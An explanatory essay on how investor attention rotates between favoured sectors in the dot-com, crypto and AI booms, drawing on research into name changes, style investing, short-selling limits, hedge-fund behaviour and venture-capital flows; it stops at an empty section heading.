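In each boom, investors' favourite sector changed every year or so. Interest moved from online shops to fibre-optic equipment in 1999 and 2000, from crypto lending to digital collectibles and virtual worlds in 2020 and 2021, and from AI chips to power and then memory between 2023 and 2025. Economists call this sector rotation, but most of the money that went into each new favourite didn't come from the previous one. Attention alone can raise prices for a while, and a fashionable name has sometimes been enough to attract it.

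### People buy what they notice

Someone buying a share can choose from thousands, but most people can sell only the shares they already own. *All That Glitters* (Barber and Odean, 2008) argues that individuals should therefore buy more than they sell of any share that attracts attention. One of its samples covered 78,000 households that used a large US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The typical household that owned shares held them in only two or three companies.

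Barber and Odean couldn't observe attention directly, so they looked for days when a share traded unusually heavily, had just moved sharply in price or was in the news. Across all shares, one broker's customers made about 1.2 purchases for every sale. The ratio was nearly two for the shares with the biggest jumps in trading and for those that had fallen the most the day before, so these customers weren't simply chasing rising prices. Professional money managers reacted least to these events. Since every purchase is also a sale, investors caught up in the excitement were presumably buying from people who cared less about it.

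Da, Engelberg and Gao (2011), in *In Search of Attention*, studied how share prices move after investor attention rises. They measured attention by Google searches for a company's ticker symbol, such as AAPL, because someone searching for "Apple" may only want a phone. For about 3,000 of the largest US companies from 2004 to 2008, they compared each week's searches with the median of the previous eight weeks. Shares with a rise in searches beat similar shares by a little over 0.3% in the next two weeks, but lost almost all of that gain within the year. The effect was stronger among shares that individuals traded more.

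A gain of 0.3% is far too small to explain a boom, but it shows the direction of the effect, which was much larger for newly listed companies. IPOs with a big rise in searches the week before did 6% better on their first day than other IPOs, and those with big first-day gains tended to do badly later. A boom also keeps attracting attention, because each large price rise is news.

### Chasing whole categories

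Many investors decide how much to put into a category such as "technology" or "emerging markets" and buy a fund, rather than choosing individual companies. *Style investing* (Barberis and Shleifer, 2003) models what happens when enough people do this.

Their model has two categories of shares and two kinds of investors. "Switchers" sell shares in the category that has done worse recently to buy shares in the one that has done better. They treat all the shares in a category alike. "Fundamental traders" buy shares that look cheap and sell those that look expensive, but not enough to cancel out the switchers' effect on prices.

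Suppose the categories are internet shares and everything else. Call the amount by which internet shares outperformed in a period the gap. With the numbers Barberis and Shleifer use in their example, the price is

price of internet shares = fundamental value + 0.4 × (last gap + 0.95 × the gap before it + 0.95² × the gap before that + …)

The price of the other shares is their fundamental value minus the same amount. The 0.95 means that switchers forget past performance slowly, and the 0.4 reflects how much their buying moves the price.

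Both categories start at 50. In period 1, good news raises the fundamental value of internet shares by 1, and there is no other news afterwards. In period 2, switchers notice the gap of 1 and push internet shares up by 0.4 and the others down by 0.4. That makes a new gap of 0.8, so they buy more in period 3. Continuing the calculation gives these prices:

| Period | Internet shares | Other shares |
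|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 1 | 51.00 | 50.00 |
| 2 | 51.40 | 49.60 |
| 3 | 51.70 | 49.30 |
| 6 | 52.07 | 48.93 |
| 10 | 51.75 | 49.25 |
| 16 | 51.00 | 50.00 |

At the peak, internet shares have risen about twice as much as the news justified. The rise then slows, which gives switchers less reason to buy, and the trend reverses. Meanwhile, the other shares lose about 2% and recover, although nothing has happened to those companies.

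That unexplained fall is the model's most distinctive prediction, and it fits the late 1990s well. Barberis and Shleifer point out that value shares, which are cheap relative to measures such as profits, did extremely badly in 1998 and 1999, even though the companies' sales and profits grew as fast as those of fashionable growth companies. Investors who held value shares fell behind because other investors preferred growth shares.

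Later tests give the theory moderate support. Joining the S&P 500 changes a company's category without changing its business. Barberis, Shleifer and Wurgler found in *Comovement* that the company's shares then move more closely with the index and less closely with shares outside it. Wahal and Yavuz (2012) found that a category's past returns helped predict the returns of the shares in it, though only in some versions of their test.

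Switchers in this model hold a fixed amount of shares and change only the mix, so they never bring new money into the stock market. Real booms attract people who owned no shares before, so the model better explains why one sector rises while another falls than why the whole market rises.

### Companies that changed their names

If labels attract buyers, a company might raise its share price just by changing its name, and companies were doing this long before the 1990s. Lamont's *Name changes as a bubble symptom* quotes Burton Malkiel's account of the "tronics boom" of about 1960, in which American Music Guild, a door-to-door seller of records and record players, renamed itself Space-Tone before its IPO. Its shares rose from $2 to $14 within a few weeks.

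Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau ran the best-known test in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001). They studied 95 companies that took an internet-style name in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the shares' gain exceeded what one would normally expect by about 74 percentage points. Rau explains in *Name Changes* that companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much as real internet companies.

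"A Rose.com by Any Other Name" found that share prices rose when companies announced a change to a dot-com name and did not later reverse, which seems to suggest that the higher prices were justified. But all the announcements came in 1998 and 1999, so much of the period after them was still part of the boom. Lamont adds that almost all of the 95 companies traded outside the main exchanges, where a few eager buyers can move a price a long way.

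After the crash, investors rewarded companies for removing ".com" from their names, as they had earlier for adding it. *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (Cooper, Khorana and colleagues, 2005) found that shares of companies that removed it after mid-2000 gained about 64% more than expected over the sixty days around the announcement. A company may have a good business reason for either change, but it is harder to think of one that explains why adding the label was worth so much in 1999 and removing it was worth nearly as much a year or two later.

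Rau and his colleagues also found that when a mutual fund changed its name to match a fashionable investment style or to drop an unfashionable one, it attracted extra money equal to about 30% of its size over the next year, though its performance didn't improve.

Crypto had its own version, though the best studies cover the 2017 boom rather than the larger one in 2021. Long Island Iced Tea, a drinks company, became Long Blockchain in December 2017, and its shares rose almost 300%. *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin, summarises their study of 82 US companies' first official filings that mentioned blockchain, the shared ledger behind crypto tokens. They classified a filing as speculative if the company had no record in blockchain and no serious commitment to it. Shares of the speculative companies jumped,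 but most of the gain disappeared within 30 days. The jumps were bigger when Bitcoin was rising. Investors hardly reacted to filings from companies that already had a blockchain business.

The reaction wasn't always a mistake. In *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?*, Autore, Clarke and Jiang found that share prices rose by about 13% on average when companies announced blockchain investments, then reversed over three months. The initial gain was larger and mostly lasted when the project was well advanced or later appeared in the company's accounts. So some investors were looking at more than the blockchain label, or at least happened to choose the right companies.

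Name changes have been less effective in the AI wave. Lamont found 33 AI-themed changes on the main US exchanges between 2023 and spring 2026, 17 of them in 2025. Several companies replaced crypto or metaverse names. The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI, and BIT Mining became SOLAI. As far as Lamont knew, few of the changes produced spectacular gains.

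The main exception was Allbirds, a struggling shoe company that announced in spring 2026 that it would become NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% in a day. Even then its market value was only $148 million, compared with $4.8 trillion for Nvidia, so the episode is little direct evidence about the large AI companies. Before the SpaceX and Anthropic IPOs, Lamont thought it was still weak evidence of the market's mood, but doubted that there was a bubble, because companies weren't yet selling unusual amounts of new shares.

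Larger companies can talk about AI instead of changing their names. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what managers said about AI with whom they hired at 721 US companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to mid-2024. Li searched managers' prepared remarks on quarterly investor calls for claims about in-house AI work, and counted AI jobs in employees' online résumés. When a company talked more about AI, it did not hire more AI staff over the next two years.

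Li found that a typical increase in AI talk (one standard deviation) was associated with an extra gain of 0.2% over three days, which turned into a loss of 1.9% within a year. A similar increase in AI staff had no immediate effect but was associated with an extra gain of 9.3% over a year. The AI staff may not have caused that gain, because well-run companies may both hire them and do well for other reasons.

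In Europe, even the small initial gain was missing. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI announcements by large companies between 2015 and 2024 and found an average loss of 0.176% over three days. Dot-com name-changers gained 74% in 1999, though most of them were tiny, while the European companies were big and had real businesses. Investors seem to have been much harder to fool with a label this time, except in very small companies.

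### From online shops to fibre, and from lending to virtual worlds

Online shops were early favourites of the dot-com boom. The toy seller eToys went public at $20 a share in May 1999, and its shares passed $80 that October. Amazon's shares peaked in December 1999, three months before the Nasdaq. By then investors were turning to software that companies used to trade with one another. The argument was that businesses buy far more from each other than consumers buy from shops. The research firm Forrester forecast that trade between businesses would make up 92% of all online commerce by 2003, according to *Managerial Actions, Stock Returns, and Earnings*.

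Investors turned next to optical equipment, since all these companies would need networks. Corvis, which made equipment for sending data as light, went public in July 2000, when most online shops had already collapsed. It had reported no revenue, yet investors valued it at about $28 billion at the end of its first day of trading. Greenwood and colleagues' study of industry booms fits this order, with software shares peaking about February 2000 and computer hardware shares about August.

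Nobody has found a clear piece of news that made investors leave the early favourites. An index of internet shares fell 45% in ten weeks in spring 2000, and *The Internet Downturn* found only modest evidence that new profit reports, forecasts or traffic figures were the cause. In Barberis and Shleifer's model, a category can lose its buyers without such news. But investors may also have reconsidered old information and decided, correctly, that online shops were going to run out of money.

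Crypto investors' attention moved faster. In the summer of 2020 they bought the tokens of Ethereum lending and trading programs such as Aave. In early 2021 they turned to non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, which record who owns a digital item, usually a picture. The auction house Christie's sold one by the artist Beeple for $69 million in March. Monthly sales on OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace, rose from less than $10 million in January to more than $3 billion in August.

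Facebook renamed itself Meta on 28 October 2021 and said its future was the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds. The company had no token to buy, so crypto investors bought the tokens of existing virtual worlds. One of these, Decentraland's, rose from less than $1 to more than $5 in a month.

Aave's token peaked above $600 in May 2021 and was at about half that price in November, when Bitcoin set its record. But deposits in lending programs like Aave kept growing until December. People went on using these programs after traders had lost interest in their tokens, probably in part to borrow money for investing in the next sector.

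### Chips, power, memory and software

After ChatGPT appeared, chipmakers were the obvious investment, and Nvidia's shares more than tripled in 2023. In 2024 investors realised that data centres might run short of electricity, and shares in the Texas power company Vistra more than tripled. Shares in the software company Palantir more than quadrupled that year. In 2025 memory chips, which hold data while a processor works on it, were in short supply, and Micron's shares more than tripled.

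Investors had expected AI to help software companies sell better products. In early 2026, they sold software shares heavily after Anthropic released AI tools for legal and other office work, because they feared that customers would need less software.

Investors had better reasons for these moves than for the fashion for virtual worlds. A data centre needs processors, power and memory together, so when one is scarce, its suppliers can raise prices and earn more. Micron's profits, for example, soared. An investor who correctly guessed the next shortage was forecasting profits, even if many others were only buying because prices were rising. But a shortage ends when suppliers build more factories, and memory companies have a long history of building too many.

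Nvidia's shares rose in 2024 and again in 2025, so investors did not have to abandon chip stocks to buy into the other sectors. The boom was spreading to more sectors, whereas in Barberis and Shleifer's model, one category can rise only if investors sell the other.

### From crypto to AI

Some crypto investors openly shifted attention toward AI. Paradigm, a venture capital firm, raised $2.5 billion for a crypto fund in November 2021. In May 2023 it removed references to crypto from its home page and described itself as an investor in research-driven technology. Co-founder Matt Huang said that AI was too interesting to ignore but that the firm was still committed to crypto.

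Equipment also moved from crypto to AI, because the graphics chips that Ethereum miners used can also run AI models. In September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT came out, Ethereum switched to a system without mining, and its miners could no longer use their chips to mine it. CoreWeave, which had started as an Ethereum miner in 2017, was already renting out its chips for other work, so it was well placed to supply AI companies.

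Bitcoin miners could not do the same, because their machines can only mine. But they had land with large grid connections. A new connection can take years to get, so AI companies were willing to pay for sites that already had one. Miners removed their machines, improved the cooling and backup power, and rented the space to companies that brought their own AI chips.

Core Scientific is an example of why bitcoin miners switched to hosting AI chips. The company went bankrupt in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. That June it signed twelve-year contracts to house CoreWeave's chips, using 200 megawatts of power, for expected revenue of more than $3.5 billion. This came to about $1.5 million a year per megawatt, and CoreWeave paid for the electricity. Ordinary mining machines then earned roughly $0.7 million a year in bitcoin per megawatt, and the electricity alone cost $0.44 million at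 five cents a kilowatt-hour. Mining income also changed daily with the price of bitcoin.

The contracts kept getting bigger. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay IREN, another Bitcoin miner, $9.7 billion over five years for AI computing. A third miner, Bitfarms, said it would stop mining by 2027. Not every mining site is suitable for AI computing. Many are far from fast network connections, and a miner can switch off when electricity is expensive, while an AI customer expects service all day.

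An investor who bought shares in a crypto miner in 2021 and kept them ended up owning an AI company without making a trade. The miner's power connections carried over to the new business, but its old machines were worth very little by then, and turning a mine into an AI data centre costs many times what the mine cost. Miners raised most of that money by borrowing or selling new shares.

### How much of the money moved?

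A simple way to measure rotation is to compare each sector's share of the total at two dates:

rotation = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in the sectors' shares

Suppose crypto falls from 20% of investment to 5%, AI rises from 10% to 40%, and everything else falls from 70% to 55%. The changes of 15, 30 and 15 points add up to 60. This total counts each point that moved twice, once in the sector that lost it and once in the sector that gained it, so the share of investment that moved is half of 60, or 30%.

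The figure can be high even if no one took money out. Suppose total investment also grew from $100 billion to $250 billion. Crypto then fell from $20 billion to $12.5 billion, while AI rose from $10 billion to $100 billion and everything else rose from $70 billion to $137.5 billion. The other sectors lost 15 points of share even though the money they received nearly doubled. The $7.5 billion that left crypto could account for at most about 8% of AI's $90 billion gain.

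A second calculation therefore helps:

the most that could have moved = total dollar losses of shrinking sectors ÷ total dollar gains of growing sectors

This is an upper limit. It can't show whether the same people made both decisions.

AI's share of US venture capital went from 35.3% in 2021, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), to 82.7% in the first nine months of 2026. Counting only two sectors, AI and everything else, that is a very large rotation of 47%. Total US venture investment also grew, from about $350 billion in 2021 to a yearly rate of about $690 billion in 2026. Funding for everything else fell by about $107 billion a year while AI's rose by about $445 billion, so most of AI's gain was extra money. Money leaving other sectors can account for at most a quarter of the gain, or a bit over a third after adjusting for inflation.

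In the earlier booms, too, investors did not simply move money from one sector to another. US venture funds invested about $8 billion across all sectors in 1995. Even if they had moved all of it to internet companies, it would have covered less than a sixth of what those companies raised in 2000. In the crypto boom, Bitcoin's share of the market value of all tokens fell by 27 percentage points, from about 70% at the start of 2021 to 43% in November, while ether's share rose from 11% to 19% and that of all other tokens from 19% to 38%. But Bitcoin's market value more than doubled over the same period, so on balance holders had not abandoned it.

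Interpreting market values requires special care because a sector's share of the market can change without any money going in. A company receives new money from investors only when it sells new shares or borrows.

People's attention clearly moved from crypto to AI in 2023, and some funds and many programmers went with it, but the figures don't support the popular story that crypto money paid for the AI wave. Venture investment in crypto companies fell from $33 billion in 2021 to about $10 billion in 2023. Private investment in AI also fell over those two years, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion worldwide, according to Stanford University figures quoted by Huxiu. Higher interest rates were reducing investment in both sectors. AI investment then rose by $240 billion by 2025, and the $23 billion a year that crypto companies had lost could have supplied less than a tenth of that increase.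 Crypto prices recovered over the same period.

### The study of 914 AI companies

In a Huxiu article published on 3 December 2026, the Chinese media account Dongcha Beating examined how investor attention moved between themes within AI. It collected 1,742 funding and valuation events at 914 companies and sorted them into themes such as computer vision, driverless cars and large models. Its main conclusion is that investors often leave a theme but rarely leave AI.

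Funding for individual AI themes sometimes fell severely, although total AI investment never fell by half in any year after 2013. Funding for office automation and other business AI dropped from $5.1 billion in 2021 to an average of less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years. Computer vision funding fell 67% after its 2020 peak, and healthcare AI funding fell 75% after 2021. Across all themes, funding fell by more than half in 14 of the 84 available year-on-year comparisons.

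Large-model developers in the database raised $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18.0 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars. Between 2021 and 2023, yearly funding fell by $9.4 billion for driverless cars and by more than $4 billion for business AI. Together, those declines are not far short of the large models' gain, so in this one step investors may have moved money directly from the older themes to the new one.

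The money for large-model developers probably didn't come from investors pulling out of earlier themes such as driverless cars. Microsoft alone reportedly agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, and it hadn't raised that by selling stakes in driverless-car companies. After 2023 the earlier themes were far too small to have supplied the money. Large-model developers raised $93.1 billion in 2025 and $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, and several abandoned themes recovered at the same time. Driverless-car funding rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $18.7 billion in 2026, above its earlier peak. The returning investors were much more selective, with Waymo taking 68% of driverless-car funding in 2024 to 2026, compared with 23% for the leader, Cruise, in 2016 to 2021.

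Huxiu's conclusion also depends on how broad the category is. Driverless cars and chatbots both count as AI, so an investor who sells one and buys the other counts as staying in AI. Hardly anyone would seem to leave if the category were all of technology, and there would be no earlier history to examine if it were only chatbots. AI investors can still leave together, as they did in the late 1980s, the one real exodus Huxiu identifies. Attendance at the main US AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

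The typical gap between a company's funding rounds fell from 13.0 months to 7.9, and the break came in 2025, not right after ChatGPT's release. Huxiu attributes the change to government investment funds, cloud companies and chipmakers, which had begun to invest tens of billions of dollars at a time. Attention reached AI in 2023, but investment surged only when this different and much richer group of investors arrived, which supports the view that the money was new.

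A "temperature" index for AI funding combines five measures, including the gap between rounds and the share of very large deals. Zero is roughly normal for the period, and the index was −0.13 in 2021 and 2.43 in 2026. 2026 remained the hottest year whichever measure was left out. The index starts in 2016, so it can't be used to compare the AI wave with the dot-com boom, and a high temperature shows only that investors were in a hurry.

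### Did scientists' attention give a warning?

Researchers work on a technology for years before the public can buy shares in it, so their interest might show where investors will go next. Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) tested this idea in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*. They started from influential papers, such as the 2017 one that introduced the design behind most large language models, and mapped who cited whom from 1994 to 2001 and from 2017 to 2024. They then checked whether patterns from the first period, combined with share prices and IPO data, could predict the second.

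Some AI researchers gained influence much as internet researchers did in the 1990s, but overall AI did not follow the earlier patterns. Chelikavada and Bennett suggest that AI was either in a new kind of bubble or not in a bubble at all.

Neither conclusion follows. One bubble isn't enough to teach a program to recognise bubbles, and its failure to recognise a second one is weak evidence about that second bubble. Their data source also limited them to 200 citing papers for each paper. This limit matters because the papers that set off a boom are the ones that exceed it, even if, as they argue, few papers do. The 2017 paper has well over 100,000 citations. Since their data end in 2024, they also could not test whether changes in publishing came before the falls of 2026.

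### Where investors went when prices fell

Investors who leave a falling sector often buy defensive shares, which belong to companies whose sales hold up in a recession because people still need products such as electricity, medicine and toothpaste. As technology shares fell in 2000, shares in utilities and in makers of everyday goods both rose by more than 40% (Mackintosh, *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, 2026). Many of these shares were cheap after two years out of fashion, and Barberis and Shleifer's model predicts such a recovery when the favoured sector stops outperforming.

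By 22 November 2026 Mackintosh saw another big rotation, with healthcare shares up 24% since late April. But the Nasdaq didn't reach its record until October, so part of that gain came while AI shares were still rising and can't have been a flight from them. Utilities were a less obvious refuge than in 2000, because investors had spent two years buying power companies because of AI, and a company that has planned new power stations for data centres will suffer if nobody builds them.

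Crypto investors had no defensive companies to buy, so many moved into stablecoins. Stablecoins rose from about 5% of the value of all tokens in November 2021 to about 18% a year later, but this was because almost everything else had lost most of its value, rather than because of a rush to safety. The total value of stablecoins was about $140 billion at both dates.

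## Why did informed investors not correct the prices?

Many professional investors thought internet shares were far too expensive in 1999, and plenty thought the same of AI shares in 2025. If enough of them had acted on that opinion, prices should have come down. But a bet against an overpriced asset can be expensive, it can lose a lot of money before it pays, and nobody knows when the price will turn. It may be more profitable to own the asset for a while and try to sell in time. During the dot-com boom, many hedge funds did just that. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy clients, and they can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones.)

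### How to bet against a share

Investors who own a share they think is overpriced can sell it. Those who don't own it can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. Before the lender's fee, an investor who sells short at $100 earns $40 if they buy back at $60 and loses $150 if they buy back at $250. A buyer can lose only the purchase price, but a short seller's loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

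A temporary loss can also end the bet. Under US rules, an investor who shorts a $100 share leaves the $100 with the broker and normally adds at least $50. After that, the account must hold at least 130% of the share's current price. The $150 meets this requirement until the price reaches about $115 (150 ÷ 1.3), so a rise of about 15% is enough for the broker to demand more money. If the investor can't pay, the broker buys the share back at the higher price. The lender can also ask for the share back at any time.

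An investor who shorted $100 of computer hardware shares in March 1999, before their final 113% rise, would have had to add about $127 to the initial $50 of collateral to keep the position open until the peak.

A put option is a safer way to make the same bet. It gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. The owner can lose no more than the cost of the option, but loses all of it if the crash comes a month after the option expires.

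### Palm and 3Com

Most claims that a share is overpriced depend on a forecast of profits. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) examined a case that did not require one.

Palm made handheld computers and belonged to 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm in an IPO. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares. It should have been worth much more, since 3Com also had its own business and more than $10 a share in cash and investments.

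Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day of trading, and 3Com closed at $81.81. So

value of the rest of 3Com = 81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63 a share

Across all of 3Com's shares, that came to about −$22 billion. A share can't be worth less than zero, because its owner can always give it up without owing anything.

In theory, an investor could buy one 3Com share, short 1.525 Palm shares and collect $63 immediately. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, the investor could use them to replace the borrowed ones and would still own a share in the rest of 3Com. The main risk was that 3Com might cancel the distribution, for example if the tax authorities refused to treat it as tax-free. Newspapers explained the anomaly the next day, yet it lasted more than two months.

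The gap between the two companies' prices lasted because hardly anyone could borrow Palm shares. The brokers and institutions that held many of them had generally agreed not to lend them immediately after the IPO. By the middle of March, short sellers had sold 19% of the shares available to the public, and by the middle of April 45%. The figure reached 148% in July, which is possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short selling grew, the gap closed.

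Borrowing Palm shares was also expensive, at up to 35% a year in July. Options prices suggest that the true cost was even higher. On 17 March, Palm traded at $55.25, but an investor who used options to lock in a sale for November could get the equivalent of only $39.12. At that price, the rest of 3Com was worth slightly more than nothing, so the trade that had looked like free money offered almost no profit.

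These costs explain why professionals didn't correct the price but not why anyone paid it. At the peak, investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares without earning any lending fees, although they could have got the same shares more cheaply by buying 3Com. Lamont and Thaler think many didn't know about the alternatives.

Lamont and Thaler found 18 share sales of this kind between 1996 and 2000. In six of them, share prices implied a clearly negative value for the rest of the parent company. All six were technology companies. These cases are about as close to proof of a wrong price as economists get, but they were unusual, and most internet shares had no parent company to compare them with.

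### Could investors short other internet shares?

If pessimists can't short a share, its price may reflect only the optimists' opinions. Suppose half of all investors think a share is worth $20 and the other half think it is worth $100. The pessimists don't buy, and if the optimists have enough money to buy all the shares, the price can be $100.

In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson argue that this happened across the internet sector. In February 2000, short sellers had sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies. They also earned about one percentage point less interest a year on the money they left with brokers, a sign that the shares were harder to borrow. By this measure, nearly half of internet shares were among the hardest tenth of all shares to borrow.

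But an extra cost of 1% a year shouldn't deter someone who expects a share to lose three-quarters of its value. Christopher Geczy, David Musto and Adam Reed examined a large bank's lending records from November 1998 to October 1999. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, they found the bank had lent dot-com shares extensively.

Battalio and Schultz found in *Options and the Bubble* that, in the weeks around the peak, investors could use options to bet against internet shares and receive about 99.5% of what an ordinary short sale would have brought in. Ofek and Richardson had found many gaps between share and options prices, which suggested that short selling was constrained. Battalio and Schultz showed that such gaps came mostly from comparing an options price at 4:02 p.m. with a share price from 4:00 p.m. or earlier. When they matched prices to the second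 and removed quotes that nobody had to honour, the proportion of gaps in their own data fell from 22% to less than 1%.

Their sample included only 14 internet companies, all with very actively traded options, so it is weak evidence about companies that had just gone public. The evidence suggests that limits on short selling kept up the prices of Palm and probably some other new listings, but they are a poor explanation for the prices of large, established internet companies.

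### When lock-ups end

A lock-up is an even stricter limit because it stops insiders from selling shares they already own, typically for six months after an IPO. Insiders often know the company best, and many have nearly all their wealth in it, so they have good reason to sell.

Ofek and Richardson found that an internet company's shares fell about 2% relative to other internet shares in the two days around the end of its lock-up. For lock-ups that ended before the March 2000 crash, they estimate a fall of about a third when the next six months are included. Insiders sold gradually, with about four per company selling each month after the lock-up ended, compared with fewer than one a month before. By the summer of 2000, almost $300 billion of internet shares had come out of lock-ups, and Ofek and Richardson believe this helped burst the bubble.

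The timing of lock-up expiries doesn't fit the crash very well. Griffin, Harris and colleagues note in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* that the amount coming out of lock-ups had jumped as early as August 1999, seven months before the peak. For individual technology companies, 40% of lock-ups ended more than three months before the share's own peak, and another 29% more than three months after it. Insider selling may well have pushed down the shares of one company after another, but it doesn't explain why the whole sector started falling in March 2000.

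### Hedge funds that stayed in

Large investors have to report their US shareholdings every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, used these reports to track 53 hedge fund managers between 1998 and 2000. In March 2000, the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales made up 31% of the hedge funds' US shares but only 21% of the whole market. The funds' returns suggest that they weren't offsetting these holdings with short sales. Even funds that specialised in short selling made no particular bet against technology until the second half of 1999.

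The fund manager Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares, and in 1999 Tiger sold almost all its expensive technology shares. Clients who saw others getting rich withdrew about a quarter of one Tiger fund's assets in the last three months of 1999. In March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund. In early 1999 Soros Fund Management had also expected a crash, but it then changed its mind and raised the technology share of its holdings from less than 20% to about 60% in a single quarter. New money came in, and the firm survived even though it lost money and clients after the peak.

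A simple calculation shows why a fund might stay in a market it considers overpriced. Suppose prices rise by *g* in a month without a crash and the fund loses *c* if there is one. Staying in pays, on average, as long as the chance of a crash that month is below

*g* ÷ (*g* + *c*)

The Nasdaq rose about 5% a month in 1999 and lost about a third of its value in the first five weeks of the crash. With those numbers, staying invested was worthwhile unless the chance of a crash was above 13% a month. A fund that expects to get out after losing only 10% will stay until the chance reaches 33% a month.

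In Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier's model of bubbles, professionals know that prices are too high but not when the others will sell. No single fund is large enough to bring the market down, so each one waits. This seems realistic for 1999, when even the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion and Nasdaq companies were together worth more than $5 trillion.

Brunnermeier and Nagel found that hedge funds were good at choosing when to sell technology shares. They held 0.54% of the average expensive technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. The technology shares they held also beat similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter, while their other shares did not outperform. This suggests skill, but luck may have helped, because the results cover only twelve quarters. The 53 managers in the study held just 0.3%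 of the stock market, so they could hardly have driven prices up themselves.

### Who bought, and who was left holding the shares?

Griffin and colleagues studied a much larger group, including 688 hedge fund firms. They estimated who decided to buy more shares in Nasdaq software and computer-services companies, leaving out holdings that grew only because prices rose.

| Share of net purchases | January 1997 to March 2000 | April 2000 to March 2001 |
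|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 64% | 36% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19% | 15% |
| Individuals, directly | 17% | 49% |
| Total | $159 billion | $75 billion |

Institutions did most of the buying while prices rose, but individuals took over as prices fell. Daily trading records also show this change around the peak. Institutions began selling in early March, while customers of discount brokers, who mostly chose shares without professional advice, bought faster as prices fell. Institutions even bought shares in Lamont and Thaler's six overpriced companies, including Palm, until about twelve trading days before the mispricing ended. They then sold while the discount brokers' customers kept buying.

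This is strong evidence against the idea that amateurs inflated the bubble while professionals stood by. It is weaker evidence that institutions burst the bubble, because from 8 March to the end of April they sold shares worth only 0.87% of the sector, and other investors bought those shares.

Not all the institutions were well informed either. Greenwood and Nagel report in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* that, near the peak, mutual funds with younger managers held more technology shares than those with older managers. The younger managers, some of whom had presumably never worked through a crash, also tended to buy after prices had risen.

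### Small investors and large holders in crypto

Bitcoin was hard to bet against until December 2017, when two Chicago exchanges introduced futures, contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The price peaked that same month. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco argued in 2018 that the two events were connected, because futures let pessimists bet on a fall in price. But futures were still available in 2021 and didn't prevent a much larger boom.

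Small investors again timed their purchases badly. *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022) tracked the use of crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from 2015 to 2022. New users arrived after Bitcoin's price rose, and about 40% of them were men under 35. The study estimated that about three-quarters of users had probably lost money on Bitcoin.

*Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) reported that large holders sold while small ones bought, both after TerraUSD collapsed and after FTX went bankrupt. By its estimate, if each crypto app user bought $100 of Bitcoin in the month they downloaded the app and every month afterwards, the median user had invested $900 by December 2022 and lost $431 of it.

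Those losses are estimates, because the researchers could see downloads but not what each person bought. They also depend heavily on the date used. A user who kept the remaining $469 in Bitcoin would have had about $1,150 on 5 December 2026, even after that week's crash. Users who sold in the panic, or whose coins were stuck at FTX, missed that gain.

Large traders may also have pushed prices up, not just sold at the right time. Griffin and Shams studied Bitcoin's 2017 rise and found that purchases with Tether came after Bitcoin had fallen, especially when it was just below a round number, as if someone were supporting the price. Tether rejected the study and called its data incomplete, and other economists disputed its conclusion. The data run from March 2017 to March 2018, so the study isn't direct evidence about the 2021 boom.

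Crypto traders could also borrow far more than shareholders could. In early 2021, some exchanges let customers hold positions worth 100 times their own money or more. At that level, a 1% move against the customer wipes out that money, so even a short seller who was right about the coming crash could easily lose everything before it happened.

### Fund managers who doubted AI shares

In October 2025, 54% of fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey said AI shares were in a bubble, and 60% said shares worldwide were overvalued. Even so, the managers' allocation to shares was at an eight-month high. In January 2026, they held 3.2% of their funds in cash, the lowest level in the survey's history.

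Clients judge most fund managers against an index. Suppose AI-related companies make up 38% of the index and rise 30% in a year, while the rest rises 5%. The index gains 14.5%. A manager who owns no AI shares gains only 5% and may lose clients, as Tiger did.

The managers who stayed invested weren't obviously wrong. The Nasdaq Composite stood at around 23,000 when they answered the October 2025 survey. It rose 20% over the next year to its record, then fell to close at 22,618 on 20 November 2026. Managers who sold near the top did very well, but those who held on through the fall had gained almost nothing by that date.

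Michael Burry, who had accused technology companies of understating their depreciation, bet against AI shares. In November 2025 his firm disclosed put options on 5 million Palantir shares. Burry said the options had cost about $9.2 million, the most he could lose on them. News reports instead gave the value of the shares, $912 million, as the size of the bet. That month he closed his fund to outside investors, telling them that his view of what shares were worth had long been out of step with the market.

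### Investors who borrowed to buy

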